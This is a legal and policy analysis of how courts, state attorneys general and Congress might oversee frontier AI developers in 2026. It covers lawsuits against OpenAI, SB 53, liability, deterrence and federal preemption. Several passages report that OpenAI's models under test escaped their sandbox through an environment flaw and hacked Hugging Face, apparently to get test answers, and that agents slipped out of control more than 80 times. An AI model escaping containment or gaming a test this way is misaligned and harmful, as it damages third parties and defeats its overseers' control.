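On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI argue that the companies cannot control what they are building. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

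Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Such remarks help show that the companies know of a danger, but they do not prove that continuing to work on AI breaks California law. The nonprofits' better evidence is about past incidents, such as AI agents escaping from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacking another company's platform.

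The nonprofits avoid *TransUnion* by suing in state court. But in 2004 California voters restricted the state's unfair competition law to plaintiffs who have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it diverted from other work to respond to a threat to its mission, so the four groups may qualify. The hacked company could show a more direct loss, but a business that depends on good relations with AI developers may prefer not to sue.

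The remedy is a harder problem. A judge would have to decide which models count as new and supervise research at five companies, possibly for years. California courts can decline unfair competition cases that would make them act as regulators, and the defendants will probably ask this court to decline. An order would also leave every other developer free to continue. The nonprofits can reply that Congress has not acted and that damages would be useless if the feared extinction happened. This is a serious point, but it also supports having a regulator with technical staff who can act before anyone is hurt.

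For disasters short of extinction, a company's ability to pay limits how much lawsuits can deter it. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most $5 billion. If it cares only about money, it will refuse to spend $6 billion on a precaution that would eliminate the risk.

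The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for part of the larger risk while they still can. That would require a near miss that injured someone and a judge willing to base damages on what might have happened. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of what insurers can cover, and would give insurers a reason to check a developer's precautions.

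### Suits without merit

Companies object that private plaintiffs bring weak cases because defending a lawsuit costs more than settling it. An agency can decide that a trivial violation is not worth pursuing, but a lawyer working for a share of the settlement has no reason to let it go. The $17 billion threat against White Castle shows that this objection has some merit. Another common example is California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about hazardous chemicals and lets anyone sue in the public interest and keep a quarter of the penalties. Private enforcers send businesses several thousand notices of alleged violations a year under the law.

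Politicians can also use private suits to overreach. Texas's 2021 abortion law let almost anyone sue a person who helped with a banned abortion and collect at least $10,000. Because officials did not enforce it, opponents struggled to find anyone they could sue to block it. A state could pass a similar law against AI companies whose chatbots give answers legislators dislike, and electing a new attorney general would not end the suits.

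Capping damages makes companies less likely to settle weak claims out of fear, but inflation erodes a fixed cap. Congress has never raised the $300,000 cap in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which has since lost more than half its value. A cap low enough to protect a start-up may be trivial for a large developer, so a cap based on revenue would work better.

Notice periods give a company time to fix a minor violation without paying anyone. They are less suitable for deaths and other irreparable harms. Proposition 65 also requires plaintiffs in warning cases to certify that they have consulted an expert and have a reasonable basis for the claim, which filters out some weak suits while adding little burden to strong ones.

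Making every loser pay the other side's legal fees would deter more weak cases, but it would also deter strong ones brought by people who cannot risk the bill. A family with a 70 percent chance of winning might not sue if losing meant owing OpenAI several million dollars. Judges can target abuse more narrowly by making plaintiffs pay the defendant's fees only when their claims were frivolous, as they already do under federal civil rights law.

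For reporting duties like those in SB 53, a state could further discourage weak suits by not allowing damages. A nonprofit would give the developer and the attorney general 60 days' notice, and could then ask a state judge to order publication of an overdue safety document. If it won, it would recover only its legal fees.

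## State attorneys general

Arbitration clauses and the federal rule on concrete injury keep many private plaintiffs out of court, but neither stops a state attorney general. The state never agreed to the company's terms of service, and it can sue in its own courts under its own laws. The president cannot fire state officials, so they are more valuable as backstop enforcers now that he can fire federal commissioners.

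### What the office can do

In the seven states that do not elect their attorney general, the governor, the legislature (Maine) or the state's highest court (Tennessee) chooses one. The offices' budgets, staff and powers differ from state to state. Wiedemann (2022), in *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General*, names consumer protection, antitrust and environmental law as the main fields in which almost all the offices are active.

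The most useful tools state attorneys general have against AI companies are state laws on unfair and deceptive practices. Many of these laws resemble the FTC Act but allow fines for a first offence, which the FTC usually cannot get. California can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law. If a company falsely advertised a chatbot as clinically tested and a court counted each of a million misled customers as one violation, the maximum fine would be $2.5 billion, though a judge could award far less.

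An attorney general can usually subpoena documents before suing, without needing a vote by a commission. The office can also sue on behalf of residents and recover money for people whose losses are too small to justify suing on their own. Companies can often move a case to federal court when the parties come from different states, but that rule does not cover suits by a state, so these cases tend to stay in state court.

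Some federal statutes add to these powers. Attorneys general can sue under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. They can also enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance, and they kept that power when the CFPB's leaders told its staff to stop work.

State attorneys general form coalitions for large cases, sharing lawyers, evidence and costs. In 1998, 46 states settled with the biggest tobacco companies for more than $200 billion over 25 years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

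### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a safety framework, violating its published framework, or failing to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general for enforcement. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under the New York law, compared with 15 days in California.

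These penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The company in the earlier deterrence example saved $10 million by leaving out a safeguard. A fine of $1 million per violation would not change its decision, even if the fine were certain, unless the state could prove more than ten violations.

The first serious incident under SB 53 fell outside the law's reporting rule. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes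 this kind of safety evaluation. OpenAI would have sent any required report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

Both laws also depend on officials from one party. California and New York have had Democratic attorneys general since 1999, so a change of party is unlikely to cause an enforcement swing there. But both offices could go easy on a developer with close ties to Democrats.

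### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general also supervise charities, which gave two of them unusual influence over OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. To turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object. In October 2025, they agreed not to, with conditions.

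Under Delaware's terms, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require precautions or halt a model's release. The attorney general receives advance notice of major governance changes. California signed its own binding agreement, which required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting.

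The two offices obtained these promises without any new AI statute. But the method worked only because a charity controlled OpenAI, so it would not work on Google or Meta. The conditions also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased model caused that harm during testing, when the power to halt a release is of little use.

### The 2026 cases

In January 2026, Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI over harm to children, and California demanded that xAI stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. From June, most state action concerned OpenAI.

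| Date | State | Step | Legal theory or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Consumer protection and public nuisance |
| August 3 | Iowa and 14 others | Send OpenAI a letter | Keep evidence, protect whistleblowers, stop the tests |
| August 24 | Alabama | Announces a subpoena | Safeguards and oversight before the Hugging Face attack |
| September 28 | Florida | Asks for a temporary injunction | No new models without independent guardrails, no minors on ChatGPT |
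| Late September | California | Serves a subpoena | Incidents involving OpenAI's models |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | File eight separate suits | Mainly consumer protection |
| October | Texas | Sues OpenAI and Altman | Consumer protection |
| November 16 | California | Announces a suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

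Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint accuses the company of failing to make ChatGPT's dangers clear to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By July the case had moved to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon, and the state had asked for its return to state court (Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI was trying to avoid a state jury. A federal judge sent the case back in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), after the dispute over where to hear it had taken up the summer.

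Two weeks later, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for the injunction (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (*Stop calling it safe*, 2026). That is much broader than changing how a chatbot talks to children, and Uthmeier wants it before any trial. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

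The attack on Hugging Face led more states to act. In a letter dated August 3, 15 states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The letter was not legally binding, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Eight of the 15 states had sued OpenAI by the end of October, including Florida, which had sued earlier, and Texas (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

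The eight suits filed on October 14 mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix add that the states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, that Montana relies partly on its privacy law, and that Iowa has a separate count over testing autonomous agents. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

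Private lawsuits helped prepare these cases. Iowa's petition cites suits by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide or gave their son fatal advice about drugs (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). OpenAI replies that it has added parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and that states should make rules for the whole industry.

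California's case focuses on OpenAI's testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it ran its tests. Its title page cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53. However, the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

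The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a subpoena served in late September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. But the complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number came out through an ordinary investigation rather than through SB 53's reporting rule.

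### Republicans who did not wait for Washington

All 15 attorneys general behind the August letter were Republicans, as were seven of the eight who sued on October 14. Xinhua calls the October effort bipartisan, but that is only technically true, since Kris Mayes of Arizona was the only Democrat. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes a "notable partisan cast" and notes that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

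Florida is the best evidence that a Republican attorney general will act when a Republican administration does not. Its attorney general, Uthmeier, sued on June 1, the day before Trump signed his order on frontier models and while the federal government was still taking a hands-off approach to new releases. But he was not isolated in his party. Governor Ron DeSantis, whom he had served as chief of staff, opposed Trump's attempts to block state AI laws.

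The October suits are weaker evidence of independence, because the FTC sent OpenAI its own demand for documents on the same day. By then, the attorneys general and Washington were moving in the same direction on enforcement, though the White House still wanted to displace many state AI laws. Greg Brockman's donation to Trump's super PAC did not deter these Republicans, but the money did not support their own campaigns.

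Bonta, a Democrat, had no reason to defend the Trump administration's policy. He sued even though OpenAI is a major employer in California and he had cleared its restructuring a year earlier, both of which gave him local reasons for restraint.

Attorneys general are more predictable when the federal government is the defendant. A database kept by Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, lists roughly 80 multistate suits against the federal government in Barack Obama's eight years as president and more than 150 in Donald Trump's first four. The party out of the White House brought nearly all of them. Coalitions against companies have more often included both parties. This is encouraging for AI oversight, because a state that wants to make up for federal neglect can sue the developer directly, without having to persuade a judge to make a federal agency act.

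### Donors who backed the winner

State enforcement could still favour particular companies. In September 2013, Florida's attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that her office was considering joining a New York lawsuit against Trump University. Four days later, her political committee received $25,000 from Trump's foundation, and about a month after the announcement her office decided not to act. Nobody proved that the donation was part of a bargain, and this case alone cannot establish that it was.

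Wiedemann, then a doctoral student at Yale, collected data on corporate donations in 230 elections for attorney general between 1990 and 2018. He used a close-election design and excluded companies that gave to both the winner and the loser. Companies connected to the winner were 3 to 6 percentage points less likely to be investigated in the next four years. The investigation rate for unconnected companies was 8 to 9 percent, so the estimates imply a reduction of between a third and three-quarters. Among companies that paid a penalty, connected ones paid two to three times less.

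These effects are much larger than those in the federal studies, such as Heitz and colleagues' work on EPA fines. But Wiedemann had little data. Only 33 elections had a margin below 5 percentage points, and only 53 of the 662 companies in those races faced an investigation. Statistically significant estimates from small samples often overstate the true effect.

Wiedemann's own checks give further reasons for doubt. Several versions of the investigation estimate were not statistically significant, and a separate test on the 22 closest elections found no effect. The penalty result is based on 36 companies. Donors whose candidate won had also paid higher fines before the election than donors whose candidate lost, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Wiedemann calls the evidence on investigations and penalties suggestive. He found a more stable effect on investment, which grew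 4 to 7 percentage points faster at connected companies, but companies might invest more for reasons unrelated to leniency.

Suppose his larger estimate is right, and ten states each have an independent 8.5 percent chance of investigating a developer. The chance that at least one investigates is about 59 percent. If the developer's donations cut one state's chance of investigating to 2.5 percent, the combined chance falls only to 56 percent. The developer would need the same reduction in all ten states to bring it down to 22 percent.

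National political money could make that easier. Wiedemann notes that companies also give to the Republican and Democratic associations of attorneys general, which can support candidates in many states. These races are also cheap by the standards of AI political spending. The 2018 race in Texas cost about $10 million in total, a tenth of what Leading the Future's backers had committed when it started.

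### Limits of the office

Few attorneys general employ people who can judge whether a test environment was secure, which is hard even for specialists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems or on prompts to control the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A judge who ordered "adequate monitoring" would have to decide whether those controls are enough.

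States can partly solve this by pooling resources. The eight October suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so a small office does not have to build a case alone. But if the lawyers have misunderstood the technology, all eight complaints contain the same mistake. Separate courts limit the damage, because a ruling in Idaho does not bind a judge in Kansas.

Consumer law is also an awkward way to regulate testing. It works best when a company has made a false statement, and OpenAI had said a lot about its safeguards. A developer that promised less would be harder to accuse of deception, so these suits could encourage companies to disclose less. In California, SB 53 reduces that danger by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

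Public nuisance law does not require a false statement, but courts may refuse to extend it this far. Wiedemann mentions an Oklahoma judge who ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over opioids. Oklahoma's highest court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. California and Florida can answer that an attack on another company's computers is closer to pollution than to a sale. This argument is stronger for the Hugging Face attack than for harmful conversations with ChatGPT.

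Several states could also win orders that conflict. One judge might require strict age checks while another restricted the personal data that OpenAI could collect from children. Most differences would be less severe, and OpenAI could comply with every order by following the strictest one. States that work together tend to settle on common terms. But the strictest order could come from one judge in Highlands County, Florida, who would then control the development of models used throughout the world, while OpenAI's competitors carried on as before. An appeals court could suspend such an order, and OpenAI would probably ask it to do so immediately.

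Politics may explain some of the timing. Six of the eight states that sued on October 14 were due to elect an attorney general 20 days later. At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept it. But Montana and West Virginia had no such election that year, and California sued after voting ended. Needing votes also gives an official a reason not to ignore dangerous products, and a judge can dismiss a weak case whatever its motive, though the company still has to pay to defend it.

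### A role in enforcing federal rules

Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress on September 24 to regulate AI development. They want a federal law that leaves state AI rules in place and gives attorneys general full authority to enforce the federal rules, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Arizona Attorney General Mayes also signed the request (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*).

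The children's privacy act is one possible model. Under the act, a state must normally notify the FTC before it sues, and it cannot start a case against a company while the FTC's own suit over the same violation is pending. That bar spares companies duplicate lawsuits, but in an AI statute it would also let a friendly commission protect a developer by filing a weak case first, much as South Carolina tried to do for Laidlaw. An AI statute could keep the notice requirement but let states sue while the FTC's case is pending, with a judge free to combine the cases and subtract any penalty the company had already paid.

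## Federal preemption of state AI law

Congress could preempt the states' own AI rules but let state attorneys general enforce federal ones, or it could leave state rules in place but bar state attorneys general from enforcing federal ones. It could also preempt state rules and bar state enforcement of federal ones, and that single act would block state enforcers and many private plaintiffs. In the earlier deterrence example, such an act cut a company's chance of a fine from 28.6 percent to 2 percent.

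### Floors, ceilings and who may enforce

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers displacement because federal rules cover a whole field, a company cannot obey both federal and state rules, or the state law obstructs Congress's goals. States can set stricter rules than the federal standard if that standard is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling.

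Whether Congress expressly preempts state law can decide whether an injured person may sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst inside a patient during surgery. The Supreme Court held that the federal medical device statute blocked his claims under state law because it bars states from adding their own safety requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld a verdict for a musician who had lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved both products, but Congress had never passed a similar bar on state requirements for prescription drugs.

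Congress must also decide who may enforce the federal rules. That is a separate choice, and existing statutes show all four combinations.

| Federal law | Can states add stricter rules? | Can states enforce the federal rules? | What remains if the federal agency stops enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health privacy | Yes | Yes | State and federal rules |
| FTC Act | Yes | No | State rules |
| Commercial email | Mostly no | Yes | Federal rules, enforced by states |
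| Approved medical devices | No | No | Very little |

### When Washington preempted state lending laws

Banking is the best historical test of a federal ceiling on state law when the federal enforcer is less willing to act than the states. North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgages in 1999, and many states followed with limits on fees, prepayment penalties and loans that borrowers could not repay. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, declared that most such laws did not apply to those banks. A companion rule barred state officials from inspecting national banks or enforcing most state laws against them. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, so it gains when a bank chooses a national charter. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters that year, though the rules may not have been their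 only reason.

In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that national banks' protection from state oversight also covered mortgage companies they owned. Michigan could no longer require Wachovia's mortgage subsidiary to register with the state, nor could it investigate complaints about the subsidiary.

In 2005, New York's attorney general began investigating whether national banks charged black and Hispanic borrowers more. The OCC accepted that New York's fair-lending law bound the banks, but argued that only the OCC could enforce it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument five to four in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), by which time the housing market had collapsed. The Court held that a state could sue a national bank, but could not use its own subpoenas to examine the bank's records first. In 2010 Congress ended the exemption for subsidiaries, made it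 harder for the OCC to preempt state law, and let state attorneys general enforce the new CFPB's rules against national banks.

In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, Ding, Quercia, Reid and White found that preemption raised the risk of default for some types of mortgage. They compared national banks with lenders that still had to obey state law, in states with strong and weak lending laws, before and after 2004. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose default rates in strong-law states rose by 6 percentage points at national banks and 3 at other lenders, while in weak-law states they rose by 4 and 3. The increase at national banks was then 3 points larger than at other lenders where preemption removed a strong law, and 1 point larger where it removed little. The estimated effect of preemption would be the difference, 2 points.

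A default does not prove that the lender abused the borrower, and this method can only partly correct for differences in how far local house prices fell. Economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani used the same 2004 change to study the wider economy. In an early version of their paper, they estimated that in states with predatory-lending laws, preemption raised annual lending by 11 percent in the counties where national banks were most important, compared with those where they were least important. House prices and employment rose with lending and then fell sharply. But national banks made only a minority of subprime loans, so preemption cannot explain the whole crisis.

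The federal substitute was also weak. Since 1994 the Federal Reserve had held the power to ban unfair mortgage practices by all lenders, but it did not issue broad rules until 2008. The banking record is therefore evidence against removing state law while the federal enforcer is passive, but it is much weaker evidence about a federal ceiling on state rules when the enforcer is active.

### What a president can do alone

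In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones.

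An order like this cannot displace a state law. The Supreme Court explained in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that federal statutes override state law but the enforcement preferences of federal officials do not. An agency can preempt state law if Congress gave it that power, which the OCC claimed to have in 2004. Trump's order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, but it regulates communications, and its authority over model developers is doubtful. The order also told the FTC to issue a policy statement, which a judge can ignore, explaining when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" forces a company to deceive people.

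The task force has to win in court like any other litigant. One of its suggested arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, also expected the effort to face legal hurdles.

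Funding conditions may work better. The order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allows. It also directs agencies to assess whether they can make other grants depend on a state's binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. A state that accepted would keep its law but stop enforcing it, so the federal government would have paid for a swing in the enforcement of state law. But agencies generally need authority from Congress to attach new conditions to grants.

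Commerce had not published its list by late April, seven weeks after the deadline (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). In June, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and Illinois legislators had almost unanimously passed one requiring independent audits of frontier developers.

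### Colorado and Minnesota

The order singled out a 2024 Colorado law requiring companies that make or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law.

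The Justice Department (2026) said Colorado's AI law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not argue preemption. That same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had ruled on the company's request to block it. The judge approved the agreement within hours (Cole, *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*). Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so his agreement was enough to protect xAI from it.

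Three weeks later, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. It covers only automated tools used for important decisions about people and drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The original law never took effect. xAI's lawsuit does not fully explain the change, because Polis and Weiser had both criticised the law and the legislature had already delayed it. The case was still pending when Polis signed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the litigation could delay the new law too.

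Minnesota defended and kept its ban on tools that make realistic nude images from ordinary photographs, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported the company (Klasfeld 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). In September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because of xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). His ruling is therefore a weak guide to whether such laws violate free speech. xAI has appealed.

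### The bills in Congress

Congress can do what the president cannot, and its members have produced several proposals.

| Date | Proposal | Federal duties | Effect on state law | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Three-year bar on laws specifically regulating model development | Discussion draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Similar duties, scaled to the developer's size | One national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | In House committees |
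| September 2026 | Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | No published text by mid-September |
| November 2026 | House Democrats' plans | Independent testing, clearer liability | Undecided | Bills expected in 2027 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first two. Their June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have CAISI license private auditors to check whether a frontier developer's precautions are adequate. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model and does not require an injury, so it would probably have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's reporting rule. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan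 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At that rate, an eleven-day violation would cost more than the $10 million safeguard in the deterrence example.

In exchange, states would lose any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office says this covers the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. General laws and laws on how people use or deploy a model would survive. The families suing over ChatGPT could probably continue, and so could most of the attorneys general, who rely on ordinary consumer and nuisance law. But California could no longer use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition case.

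Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but opposes it as written. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how broadly courts would interpret it. He would accept preemption if Congress displaced only state rules on audits, transparency and incidents, and replaced each with a working federal rule. He also points out that CAISI could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

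The audits in this bargain would depend more on the administration than preemption would. A company could invoke preemption in any court as soon as it took effect, whoever was president. The audits would require CAISI to write rules, license auditors and impose fines, and CAISI would answer to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. If the administration lost interest, developers would keep their protection from state law while their federal duties lapsed. Trahan's office says state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, which would reduce this risk, but they would have little to enforce if CAISI never wrote the detailed rules.

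The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees and lists no later action.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a tougher bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would therefore provide the legal basis and the appeal that Anthropic lacked in June. But the government could also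 choose not to block a model, and if the bill overrode state law, no state could step in with its own rules.

### What the midterms change

Bills not enacted by January 3, 2027 expire with the current Congress, and Democrats then take control of both chambers. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan plans separate bills on independent testing and on companies' liability for harmful AI systems. Neither idea requires Congress to preempt state law. Trahan accepted preemption in June to get a Republican partner, and she will have less need for one once her party holds the majority. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to act.

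In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that a stronger bill with narrower preemption will pass in the first few months of 2027. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

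The main obstacle to mandatory AI rules is getting Trump to sign them. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for such rules, but he also wants preemption, which only Congress can give him. The most likely deal would trade mandatory rules for preemption, much like the June draft. Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, which are harder to veto.

If Democrats win either chamber in the midterms, they can block any bill that bans state AI regulation without setting a federal standard, until at least January 2029. That would help protect existing state laws but would not guarantee a federal one. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though a federal standard is possible.

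### The case for one national rule

Trump's order argues that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, particularly for start-ups. This is a good argument about laws on hiring software, which thousands of small companies use. It is weaker for frontier models, because the June draft places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are also nearly identical, as Bullock notes, and the draft copied some of California's almost word for word. The rules still differ in some ways, such as how quickly a developer must report an incident, but a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest.

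If every developer follows California's rules everywhere, this creates a democratic problem, because voters in Texas live under a law that they had no part in making and that their own legislature cannot relax. Congress, by contrast, represents both states.

National security is a better reason for federal rules. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require secret intelligence and specialists whom few states employ. Bullock argues that the federal government needs years to build this expertise and should start before a crisis. He also doubts that Illinois can run its new audit system well, since developers will choose and pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Congress could build this capacity without displacing any state law, but preemption was in the June draft because Republican votes depended on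 it.

States also try out ideas before Congress adopts them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as laboratories for AI legislation, and the June draft borrowed from their work. A ceiling would stop these experiments while the technology is still changing quickly.

### Drafting a law that survives neglect

A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force, but it can fail if it is too general. The federal car-safety statute provided that meeting its standards did not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose among several safety devices. An AI statute should therefore state that it displaces a state law only when a company cannot obey both.

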